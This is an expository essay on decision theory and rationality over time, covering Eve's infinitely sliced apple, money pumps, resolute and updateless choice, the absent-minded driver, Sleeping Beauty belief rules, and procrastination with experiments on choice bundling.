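He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no decision rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules can save Eve without binding. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent uses its initial beliefs and utilities to compare complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision problem it might face. It then does what the best strategy prescribes. This form of policy-level choice allows Eve to refuse slice 101 because her strategy is to take only the first hundred.

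Causal decision theory ranks that strategy above taking every slice, which is what the theory requires of Eve when she judges each slice separately. Taking the first hundred slices is worth almost 1, and taking them all is worth −9. The theory therefore recommends that Eve adopt a different rule for the whole series, if she can.

Bales defends causal decision theory against objections of this kind in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*. One possible defence is that every course open to Eve is worse than some other, so any theory will leave her with less than she could have had. But this does not justify choosing one of the worst courses. Eve misses less than a thousandth of a unit if she stops after ten slices, and is nearly 10 units worse off if she never stops.

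Meacham's alternative also has difficulties. He imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go. Like the naive agent, she would be acting on a plan she is unlikely to carry out.

### What the apple means for money pumps

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* uses the apple as its main example to question money-pump arguments. Like the wine owner who trades away every voucher, Eve has reasonable preferences, yet a series of attractive offers ruins her. Bartha and colleagues argue that her reasoning puts her in much the same position as someone with intransitive preferences.

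Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar series of bets devised by Vann McGee. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if tails comes up on toss 1, and loses $1 if it never comes up. The second loses $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1, and wins $9 if it first comes up on toss 2. The third loses $10 if tails first comes up on toss 2, and wins $21 if it first comes up on toss 3. Later bets follow the same pattern with larger sums. Each bet has a positive expected payoff, such as 25 cents for the second and 12.5 cents for the third. But someone who accepts all of them always loses $1. If tails first comes up on toss 2, for example, they win $9 on the second bet and lose $10 on the third.

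Bartha and colleagues also consider whether Eve could escape by revising her beliefs about what she will do. Suppose refusing a slice ends the offers. Eve initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance she will take every slice, and that otherwise she has an even chance of stopping at each offer. After ten slices, she should be about 91 percent confident that she will take them all. She can gain less than a thousandth of a unit by going on, so she should stop. But if she foresees this, she knows from the start that she will not take them all, so she has no reason to stop. In the original puzzle, revising her beliefs does not help even temporarily, because taking the slice is better whatever she believes about the rest.

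Kowalczyk thinks it is an overreaction to reject money-pump arguments in general. He argues that some versions of the puzzle involve unreasonable preferences, and that in others the problem is the set of options.

In one of Kowalczyk's versions, each slice also shortens the time Eve can stay in the Garden. If she takes the first slice, she must leave at half past one instead of staying forever. The second moves her departure to a quarter past one, and so on. If she takes every slice, she must leave at exactly one o'clock. Eve is always willing to give up half her remaining time for a tiny piece of apple, although she would give up almost the whole apple for a moment longer in the Garden. Kowalczyk blames these extreme preferences for her ruin.

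If Eve instead stays in the Garden until she suddenly has to leave, her earlier outcomes do not gradually approach the final one. In that case, Kowalczyk blames the set of options, which has no best member. This diagnosis does not undermine money-pump arguments with finitely many options. The person with circular preferences among three jobs, for example, can lose money in just three trades. The apple is therefore a good reason to distrust money pumps that require an infinite series of offers, but a weak reason to reject the others.

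### Can a series of choices be irrational?

On one view, Eve is irrational to take every slice even though she is right to take each one. Tenenbaum and Raffman defend a similar view of the writer who takes too many days off. Arntzenius and colleagues object that a rule about the whole series of choices could not motivate anyone, because agents always face particular decisions at particular times.

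Arntzenius and colleagues consider Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He is certain that no choice influences the others. Since no single answer affects whether he wins, he is indifferent each time and always says "0". They think Fred may have made a mistake at the start. If he could have formed an intention that made him more likely to say "1" infinitely often, he should have. If he could not, they hold that he made no irrational choice. Someone who accepts rules for whole series of choices can say that Fred's answers are irrational together, although each is permissible.

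A rule for the whole series would not determine what Eve should do at any particular slice. She can obey "take only finitely many slices" whether or not she takes this one, as long as she eventually stops. The rule is a basis for condemning her series afterwards, but to act on it she needs a more specific policy, such as stopping after slice 100, which gives her a reason to refuse slice 101.

Hedden, in *Time-slice rationality*, rejects rules of this kind. He argues that, for rational evaluation, a person's relation to their later self is not importantly different from their relation to someone else. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, divides Hedden's position into the claim that all requirements of rationality concern a person at a single time and the claim that a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.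 If this is right, the advisers in their cubicles are more than an analogy, because Eve at slice 37 is related to Eve at slice 38 just as one adviser is related to the next.

In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) explains the main motivation for this view. What is rational for someone to do should depend on their present perspective, but they may not have access to facts about their past, such as a plan they made yesterday and have forgotten. A rule to follow the plan they now believe they made would avoid this problem, because it concerns only their present beliefs. The argument therefore does not rule out giving weight to plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) goes further and defends at least one requirement that extends over time, which is to fill in the details of incomplete plans.

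Doody also tries to explain why some series seem irrational even if no such requirement exists. A game-show contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, then changes their mind and takes the box with a skiing holiday, losing the voucher. Another contestant does not know which holiday is in which box, makes a reasonable guess about where to put the voucher, and also loses it. Only the first contestant seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves. The first contestant passed up a chance to do so, because taking the beach holiday would have hidden the change of mind.

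This explanation works less well for Eve. The slices she has already taken are not embarrassing, and refusing another would not hide any earlier mistake. Her series of choices seems irrational because she can foresee the disaster. Hedden (2015), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, compares such cases to tragedies in which the protagonist can foresee that his own desires will ruin him. On Hedden's view, foreseeing the disaster gives Eve a reason to refuse a slice only if refusing now would help prevent it.

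### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that it can be rational to be resolute, that is, to carry out a plan one has already made. Gauthier defends this by comparing the result of carrying out the plan with what the agent could have expected without one. Suppose Eve has planned to stop after slice 100. If she keeps to this plan, she stays in the Garden with almost all the apple. Without it, she would have taken every slice, so on this comparison she should refuse slice 101.

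The obvious objection is that Eve's choice at slice 101 is whether to take that slice, not whether to have had a plan, and taking it gives her more apple. Breaking her plan once, or even a million times, and then stopping would leave her better off than keeping to it, and only breaking it infinitely often would ruin her.

A defender of resolute choice therefore needs to explain why Eve should not break her plan just once. The best explanation is that she would have the same reason to take slice 102 and every slice after it. If she considers it good enough now, consistency requires her to act on it every time. This is true even if taking slice 101 would not cause her to take any other slice, because the same reasoning would produce all of her choices.

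In McClennen's version of resolute choice, an agent changes her preferences when she adopts a plan, so carrying it out does not conflict with the preferences she has at the time. Eve would then prefer to refuse slice 101. But the original puzzle did not give her the option of changing her preferences in this way. This version also gives up the claim that an agent with Eve's original preferences can rationally act against them.

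### Choosing as if one had not yet learned anything

Updateless decision theory is a more general form of policy-level choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it had before making any observations, whatever it later learns. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it takes only the box with $1 million, even though it can see $1,000 in the other. The predictor expects this, so the agent usually gets the million.

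In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue that this choice is not rational once the agent has seen the money. Leaving $1,000 behind cannot make the million more likely to be there. The policy is best only from the perspective of someone who does not know what the boxes contain, and the agent now does. DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but denies that merely intending to take one box binds the later self.

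The strongest case for updateless choice comes from the drawbacks of binding oneself in advance. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to the city only if the driver foresees that they will pay on arrival. DiGiovanni quotes Joe Carlsmith, who points out that the traveller would willingly rig a bomb to blow off their own arm if they failed to pay, and asks why they should not simply pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni replies by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values their survival as much as they do, meets them in the city. If the driver, now harmless, demanded that she burn $5, she would have no reason to do it. DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of the traveller after arriving.

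Eve's case is different because she learns nothing that makes her original policy less attractive. At slice 101, she knows only what she expected to know when she decided to stop after slice 100. DiGiovanni's objection that the policy ignores new evidence therefore does not apply to her. The objection that her intention may not control what she does later still applies. Both sides can agree that Eve should have made herself the kind of agent that stops, but they disagree about whether she has any reason to stop if she has not bound herself.

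Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory would give her such a reason if a single procedure produced all her choices, because her decision would then determine what she does at every slice. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a critic who says that almost no academic decision theorists accept this theory, but replies that better-defined variants could achieve what the theory was meant to do.

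If Eve treats all her later choices as fixed, she prefers to take slice 101, so refusing it goes against her present preference. If her decision settles how she will respond to the same reason in future, she is choosing between policies. She prefers one that stops at slice 100 to one that never stops, so refusing is consistent with her preferences over outcomes. But if her choices really are independent, refusing this slice does not make her more likely to refuse later ones, and Arntzenius and colleagues' argument for taking it is hard to reject.

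### Choosing a policy when none is best

Even if Eve can choose a policy, she has no best one, because for any finite number of slices, taking one more is better. Kowalczyk regards such cases as rational dilemmas, in which no choice is permissible. The argument relies on a standard consistency condition: an option that is permissible in a large set must also be permissible in any smaller set that contains it. If Eve may choose ten slices from all the finite numbers, she may also choose ten when the only alternative is eleven. But eleven is better, so she may not choose ten in either case. The same argument rules out every other finite number.

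Meacham avoids this result by allowing any choice whose value is close enough to 1, the highest value Eve could approach. If she has to come within a thousandth of a unit, she may stop after ten slices or any larger number. This violates the consistency condition, since she may choose ten from the infinite set but not when the only options are ten and eleven. Giving up the condition seems reasonable, because Eve can choose the best option when there are only two, but not when there is always a better one.

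However, choosing among the permitted policies is not enough to save Eve if she can keep changing her mind. After ten slices, she may either stop or take another, because stopping at ten and stopping at eleven are both permitted. The same is true after each later slice. She could therefore take every slice, because each one is part of some permitted policy, even though no permitted policy includes them all. Meacham acknowledges that his theory allows Eve to stop but does not require it. By contrast, the theories of McClennen and Gauthier can require her to stop if she has already adopted a plan to do so.

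Eve therefore has to pick a number and keep to it. She had no special reason to choose 100 over 101, so the number will be somewhat arbitrary and it will be tempting to reconsider. But she did have a reason to choose some finite number, and she will lose the protection of that limit if she chooses again whenever she sees a possible improvement, like a wine owner who keeps moving the date.

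## The absent-minded driver: one choice made at two moments

Eve can count slices, so she can follow a rule such as stopping after slice 100. An agent that cannot count may have no rule that leads to the outcome it wants. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with a driver planning his trip home from a bar. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

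The driver wants to continue exactly once, but no fixed choice lets him do that. If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1.

### The best plan from the bar

The driver can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. Suppose he continues with probability p each time. He gets home if he continues and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is:

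4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff is 4/3. Over nine trips, on average, he leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would do almost as well, with an expected payoff of 1.25.

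He has to toss the coin again at each exit. If he tossed it once in the bar to decide between "always leave" and "always continue", he would get either 0 or 1, so he could never average more than 1.

### Why the plan looks wrong at an exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he gives each exit a probability of one half, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 1. He therefore wants to leave, even though his preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

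If he accepts this reasoning, however, he will do so at the first exit, where leaving gives a payoff of 0. He may notice this and infer that he would have left at any earlier exit, so this one must be the first. But then he should continue, and if he continues for that reason, he can no longer be sure that this is the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call the reasoning circular.

The figure of 2 is correct for a single departure from a plan of always continuing. If a passenger picked one of the two exits at random and made the driver leave there, the driver would get 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. But the calculation is a bad guide for the driver, because if he follows it, he departs from the plan at every exit he reaches.

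Having a coin does not remove the conflict. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. Every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so at an exit he gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. He now considers using a different p here and at any later exit. This would be worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit, and p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p if he is at the second:

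(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

This is highest, at 1.8, when p is 1/3. Keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6, so he wants to leave more often than he planned. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit gets only 1 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein find that the only plan he would not want to change when he reaches an exit is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

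### Holding the other choice fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver should think differently in the bar and on the road, but that the two ways of thinking do not conflict. They start from the claim that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, not what to do at the other. He knows that he would reason the same way at both, so a plan is stable only if following it is right at each exit when he expects to follow it at the other. His beliefs about where he is must also fit the plan.

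Let c be the probability that he continues at the other exit. He is then at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + c) and at the second with probability c/(1 + c). At the first, leaving pays 0 and continuing pays c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c on average. At the second, leaving pays 4 and continuing pays 1. Continuing is therefore better than leaving by:

(4 − 6c)/(1 + c)

If c is below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should leave for certain. Neither fits a plan to do the same at both exits. Only when c is exactly 2/3 is he indifferent:

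| Where he is | Probability | Payoff from leaving | Average payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second exit | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The plan he made in the bar is therefore stable. On this account, the driver who wanted to switch to 1/3 mistakenly treated his present decision as a decision about both exits.

Because the driver is indifferent, he has no reason either to follow the plan or to abandon it. He could leave for certain this time and expect to lose nothing. The argument also depends on the coin. Without one, a driver who expects to continue at the other exit should leave, and one who expects to leave there should continue, so neither fixed plan is stable. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) hold that the puzzle is strongest in this version. They argue that what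 is rational depends on the options available, and that an agent may have no random device.

Piccione and Rubinstein also object that holding the other choice fixed is only an assumption. Aumann and colleagues call control over the other exit a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now is a one-off event and is no evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances recur. The same disagreement arose over Eve's advisers, and the driver's case does not settle it.

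Piccione and Rubinstein add a test in which the driver can control his later choices. At each exit, a computer program works out what he should do. He can carry out the result or replace the program with one that continues with a different stated probability from then on. If the program's probability of continuing is 2/3 and the alternative's is 1/3, a driver who assumes that he kept the program at any earlier exit expects 1.8 from replacing it and 1.6 from keeping it. But if he accepts that reasoning, he replaces the program at the first exit and averages only 1, and his assumption about earlier exits is false whenever he reaches the second.

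Gilboa removes the difficulty by describing the problem differently in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*. He argues that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path, so he treats the driver as two agents with the same interests. Either agent may act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always leaves and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, because the one who continues comes first half the time. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver, who has one rule for both exits, can't achieve this.

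### Beliefs about which exit this is

The driver's expected payoff is 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit, although he is following the same plan. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that in the bar he would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at any exit he would refuse it. The payoffs differ because the nine typical trips include 15 arrivals at an exit, with six of the trips reaching two exits. Only those six have a positive payoff, and an average over arrivals counts each of them twice.

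This shift in belief would occur even if the driver had no choice to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves with probability 1/2 at each exit. At the start, the passenger thinks the car has a 1/2 chance of leaving at the first exit. On arriving at an exit, a passenger who weights each exit by the chance of reaching it should think it is the first with probability 2/3, and so that the car will leave at the first exit with probability 1/3. The probability has changed without any new information. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's evaluations shift in this way, but argues that the driver is in no serious danger of abandoning his plan as a result.

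Counting arrivals is one of two main rules for such beliefs. The rules get their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Thirders" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads. "Halvers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake.

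Thirding makes the driver's probability of being at each exit proportional to the expected number of arrivals there. Halving keeps the probability each complete trip had when he was in the bar, then divides it equally among the exits he reaches on that trip. If he continues with probability 2/3 at each exit, his probability of being at the first exit is 3/5 under thirding and 2/3 under halving.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that a halver can lose money. Suppose each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she is a halver who considers only the present bet, she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. She can remain a halver and avoid the loss if she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking. Accepting then gives her an even chance of winning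 $1.10 or losing $2, so she refuses.

Whether a belief rule works well therefore depends on the decision theory paired with it. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, notes that Piccione and Rubinstein implicitly use evidential reasoning when they let the driver choose one p for both exits. But they fix the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5, though an evidential reasoner should expect it to vary with p. The table gives the plan that each combination of belief rule and decision theory supports when the beliefs and the plan are consistent with each other.

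| Decision theory | Belief rule | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Evidential | Thirding | About 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Causal | Halving | About 0.74 | 1.32 |

A causal driver considers changing his choice at one exit at a time. A trip that reaches both exits gives him two chances to make the change, so he is right to count that trip twice. An evidential driver assumes that if he makes the change at one exit, he makes it at both, so counting the trip twice would give it too much weight. If he uses halving, which counts the trip once, he compares plans by 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

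In an earlier draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) argues that there is no paradox for halvers. But halving avoids the paradox only if the driver's beliefs about where he is change with the plan he is considering. If he keeps the probability that he is at the first exit fixed at 2/3, he will want to change p for both exits from 2/3 to 5/12.

The agreement in the first two rows holds well beyond this example. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that the best plan made in advance is always stable for an evidential agent that uses halving and a causal agent that uses thirding. But a stable plan may not be the best one. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an agent chooses left, centre or right at two moments that it can't tell apart. It gets 5 for choosing left and then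 right, and nothing otherwise.

A causal agent that plans always to choose centre sees no reason to change, since choosing differently at only one moment still gets it nothing. An evidential agent sees that choosing left or right with equal probability at both moments would give a payoff of 5 a quarter of the time, or 1.25 on average. When all the agent's choices fall into one information set, as they do here and on the highway, any plan that is stable for the evidential halver is the best plan.

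Some writers judge the driver's plan only from the bar, before he sets out. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that a team or an AI agent should judge any change in its behaviour by how it affects the payoff expected before the start. The agent then doesn't need beliefs about situations that its plan never leads to. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, also assume that players choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best plan from the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they have no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. A driver who hasn't committed to a plan still has to decide what to do when he sees an exit.

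### When "just once more" is a real option

To get his best outcome, the driver must continue past the first exit and leave at the second. He can do this reliably only if he can tell the two exits apart.

| What the driver has | Best rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always continue | 1 |
| A coin | Continue with probability 2/3 | 1.33 |
| A landmark at one exit, but he doesn't know which | Leave at the landmark | 2 |
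| A clock or a count of exits | Continue once, then leave | 4 |

A count of past actions removes the problem completely. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains that players who know how many actions have been played can distinguish any two points on the same path, so they cannot be absentminded. The landmark helps less. If a petrol station is equally likely to be at either exit, the driver can use it to act differently at the two exits, but he gets the order wrong half the time. This could give him the same payoff as Gilboa's two agents with different rules.

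A coin can't guarantee that he acts differently at the two exits, and he continues at the first and leaves at the second on only two trips in nine. The coin is also less useful on a longer road. If home is at the third exit and both earlier exits pay 0, the best random rule pays only about 1.05 on average. If home is at the fourth exit or later, no random rule beats always continuing, which pays 1. A driver who can count the exits gets 4 in every case.

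Even an unreliable memory can help the driver more than a coin does. Suppose that at the second exit he has a probability m of remembering the first. He leaves if he remembers an exit and otherwise continues with probability p, so his expected payoff is 4p − 3(1 − m)p². If m is 0.2, the best p is 5/6, which gives him an expected payoff of about 1.67. Once m reaches 1/3, he should always continue when he remembers nothing, so he no longer needs the coin. His expected payoff is 2 when m is 1/3 and 2.5 when m is 1/2.

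Randomising is most useful when an agent's choices have to differ but the agent cannot coordinate them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and cannot contact its operator for a day. If the system follows a fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the operator learns little about what people like. If each phone chooses at random, the operator can compare the results. It doesn't matter to the operator which phone shows what, but the order of the driver's choices matters to him, and a coin cannot control that order.

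A driver who thinks "I'll continue just this once" can therefore do so only if something will be different at the next exit. Otherwise, like the forgetful agent at the button, he will make the same choice again and end up at the motel.

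## The phone call: expecting to choose tomorrow as one chooses today

The driver makes the same choice at both exits because he cannot tell them apart. Someone who knows what day it is and remembers yesterday can act differently tomorrow, but may have good reason to think they won't. Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* (2010) gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who has an important phone call to make but has spent the week playing the computer game Farmville.

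Like Akerlof with the box of clothes, the professor gives extra weight to the present and keeps planning to call a little later. By the end of the year, he has noticed that his plans don't determine what he later does, so he stops comparing plans. He can only decide whether to call or play now, and which is better depends on what he will do later.

If he will call this afternoon anyway, he should play Farmville now, because he will enjoy himself more and the call won't be delayed much. If he would otherwise never call, he should call now, because a few unpleasant minutes are better than a long period of guilt. After a year of playing, he thinks he will probably never call if he doesn't do it now, so he picks up the phone. But if he is about to call now, he would surely do the same in a similar situation later, so he can leave the call until then. He puts the phone down. Now that he is inclined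 to play, he expects to play later too, so calling now looks better again.

Schwarz concludes that causal decision theory gives the professor no recommendation. Whichever act he leans toward, his leaning is evidence about his later choices that favours the other act. The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo had the same problem with Death's prediction.

Under evidential decision theory, the professor asks what he should expect given each act. If he plays now, he will very probably play later as well, and the call will never happen. If he calls now, he would very probably have called later too. In effect he compares "always be productive" with "never be productive", so he should call. A causal theorist replies that the professor can't choose between these policies because he controls only what he does now, and a year of broken plans shows how little control he has over what he does later.

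### The book review as Newcomb's problem

The professor has also been putting off a book review. Unlike the call, it takes more than one day, so he needs his later self to cooperate. Suppose it takes two days, a day's work feels like a burden of 3 if he does it today and 1.5 if he does it later, and the finished review is worth 6 to him now.

| | He works later | He plays later |
|---|---|---|
| He works today | 6 − 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | −3 |
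| He plays today | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0 |

If he will work later, he can leave the whole review until then. If he won't, a day's work today is wasted. Playing is better in both cases, so under causal decision theory he should play, and leaning towards playing gives him no reason to reconsider. Under evidential decision theory, he compares 1.5 for working on both occasions with 0 for playing on both, so he starts the review. The choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with playing in place of taking both boxes. Schwarz adapts the standard taunt against causal theorists, asking why they aren't productive if they are so smart.

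The comparison is imperfect because the predictor has already filled the box, but the later self has not yet chosen. Reading half the book today may make it easier to continue tomorrow, and causal decision theory counts that influence. With these numbers, if playing today means he will never write the review, he should start as long as starting gives him more than a two in three chance of finishing. The two theories disagree only about the part of that chance that today's work is evidence for but does not cause.

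### How much delay the link removes

Suppose the phone call costs 3 on the day the professor makes it, each day of delay costs 1 on the following day, and he counts everything after today at half its value. This is present bias with a beta of 1/2. If he waits today and calls with probability q on each later day, he will delay for 1/q days on average, counting today. Waiting therefore costs him:

½ × (3 + 1/q)

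If the professor is sure to call tomorrow, waiting costs 2, while calling now costs 3. If he has a one in ten chance of calling on each later day, waiting costs 6.5, and he should call now. Waiting and calling now are equally good only when q, his chance of calling on each later day, is 1/3. If he can leave his choice to chance and expects to treat every day alike, he can settle by causal reasoning only on calling with probability 1/3 each day. This costs 3 as seen from today, the same as calling at once, and the average delay is two days.

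Now suppose that one probability, p, governs every day including today, so that changing it today changes it for all the others. The cost as seen from today is:

3p + (1 − p) × ½ × (3 + 1/p) = 1 + 1.5p + 1/(2p)

This is lowest when p is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

| Chance of calling each day | Cost of waiting today | Cost of the whole policy | Average delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 6.15 | 9 |
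| 1/3 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 0.58 | 2.4 | 2.73 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.79 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0 |

Like Asheim's agent, he cannot keep to the best probability, 0.58, if he treats his later choices as fixed, because waiting then costs 2.4 and calling costs 3.

Linking the choices reduces the average delay from two days to about 0.7, and the remaining delay comes from present bias. Without the bias, any policy costs 3 for the call plus 1 for each day of delay, so it is best to call at once. In this model, whenever the unlinked probability is below 1, the best linked probability is its square root. For Akerlof and the box of clothes, with no free shipment to wait for, the unlinked probability is 0.1, with an average delay of nine days, and the linked probability is about 0.32, with an average delay of about two days.

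An evidential agent that compares only "always call" with "never call" will call immediately. By its own present standard, which gives extra weight to today, this has a disutility of 3, no lower than that of the causal agent's policy. Calling immediately does better only if we remove that extra weight. Its disutility is then 3, compared with about 3.7 for the linked policy and 5 for the unlinked policy.

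### Today's choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people often resist temptation by linking their choices in this way. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes someone deciding whether to go jogging in the wind and rain or stay in bed. If only the next hour matters, staying in bed is better. But she may see today's choice as the best evidence she has of what she will do tomorrow and next week. She would then lose the belief that she is someone who keeps fit by staying in bed. Ainslie uses the term "bundling" for choosing between two series of mornings like this.

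Bundling can change the choice if she discounts hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give an example in which a person divides the value of a reward D days away by 1 + 0.003D. This person prefers $500 now to $1,000 in a year, which is worth about $477 to them today. They then face the same choice three times, a year apart, and must choose the same option each time.

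| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 each time | 500 | 239 | 157 | 895 |
| $1,000 a year later each time | 477 | 313 | 233 | 1,024 |

The series of larger rewards is better than the series of smaller ones, because the smaller reward is preferred only in the first pair. Bundling the choices helps under simple present bias, since the extra weight applies only to a reward available today. Under steady discounting, bundling would change nothing, because the later pairs would be scaled-down copies of the first.

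However, if the person is free to choose differently each time, the best series as seen from today, worth $1,047, is to take the $500 now and wait for the $1,000 on both later occasions. The person will therefore wait today only if something persuades them that they cannot have the $500 "just this once". On Ainslie's view, they fear that giving in today would show that they will give in later. The fear need not be great, because waiting today costs about $23, while waiting on both later occasions is worth about $151 more than giving in on both. Waiting today is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of waiting later by more than 15 percentage points.

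Ainslie and colleagues point out that this would explain why people look for reasons to treat a case as special, such as being on vacation or it being New Year's Eve. People wouldn't need such excuses if today's choice set no precedent for later ones.

### Experiments on bundled choices

In Stein and Madden's experiment, 252 people made hypothetical choices between $500 now and $1,000 later. In some conditions, they would receive these totals in three or nine instalments. People would typically accept a wait of 266 days for a single payment, 443 days per instalment for three instalments and 715 days per instalment for nine. Earlier experiments had increased the total as they added rewards, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums, but here the totals stayed the same. The results were close to what hyperbolic discounting predicts, although individuals varied too much to confirm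 a match.

The phone call is a cost, and bundling may work better for costs than for gains. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains in Cigarette Smokers* reports that difference in its title. But when a single answer fixes the whole series, as in Stein and Madden's experiment, people have bound themselves and do not have to rely on a precedent.

Two earlier experiments, by Kirby and Guastello (2001) and Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010), came closer to testing Ainslie's idea. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, reports that each compared three groups. One group could choose freely on each occasion. A second could too, but the experimenters suggested to them that their first choice would usually predict their later ones. A third had to make one choice for all occasions. In both experiments, the suggestion made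 people more patient, and requiring a single choice made them more patient still. Stein and Madden add that in Kirby and Guastello's experiment the suggestion had a significant effect for food but not for money.

Ainslie and colleagues find serious faults in both experiments. Kirby and Guastello told participants they would make further choices later, but never asked them to. They also presented the link between present and future choices as a fact, so participants may have done what the experimenters seemed to want.

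In their own experiment, 230 students chose between real payments of $10 to $300 that day and larger payments 28 days later. Some students saw one choice at a time, while others saw two or three together, spaced 35 days apart. In the statistical model, the share of choices that fitted steady discounting was 29.5 percent for single choices and 73.7 percent for choices in a series. The model accounted separately for the effect of requiring some students to make the same choice throughout a series.

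This is good evidence that seeing several choices together makes people more consistent. It is weaker evidence for precedents, because the students made all the choices in one sitting and did not have to predict what a later self would do. Steady discounting also does not imply patience, since the estimated discount rates did not fall when choices came in a series and, if anything, rose.

### When thinking about tomorrow makes things worse

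Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found that reminding people of tomorrow's choice weakened their resistance to temptation today. If people expect to choose tomorrow as they choose today, the reminder should strengthen it. In one experiment, they offered 160 students a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt.

| What students knew about next week | Share choosing the cookie now |
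|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.5% |
| They would have the same choice again | 70% |
| They would receive a yogurt | 90% |
| They would receive a cookie | 42.5% |

The students behaved like the professor when he expects to call in the afternoon. Expecting a virtuous choice tomorrow made indulgence today seem acceptable, and just knowing they would have the choice again had part of the same effect. The difference between the first and last groups was too small to be significant, so expecting a bad choice tomorrow did not clearly improve today's choice.

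Their expectations were also too optimistic. In a similar experiment with magazines, 67 percent of participants predicted that they would pick a serious one the following week, but only 36 percent of a comparable group did. When people chose between 100 rupees now and 175 in two weeks, expecting to choose again raised the share who took the smaller sum from 37 to 65 percent. The whole increase came from people who scored high on self-control, because most of the others took the smaller sum either way.

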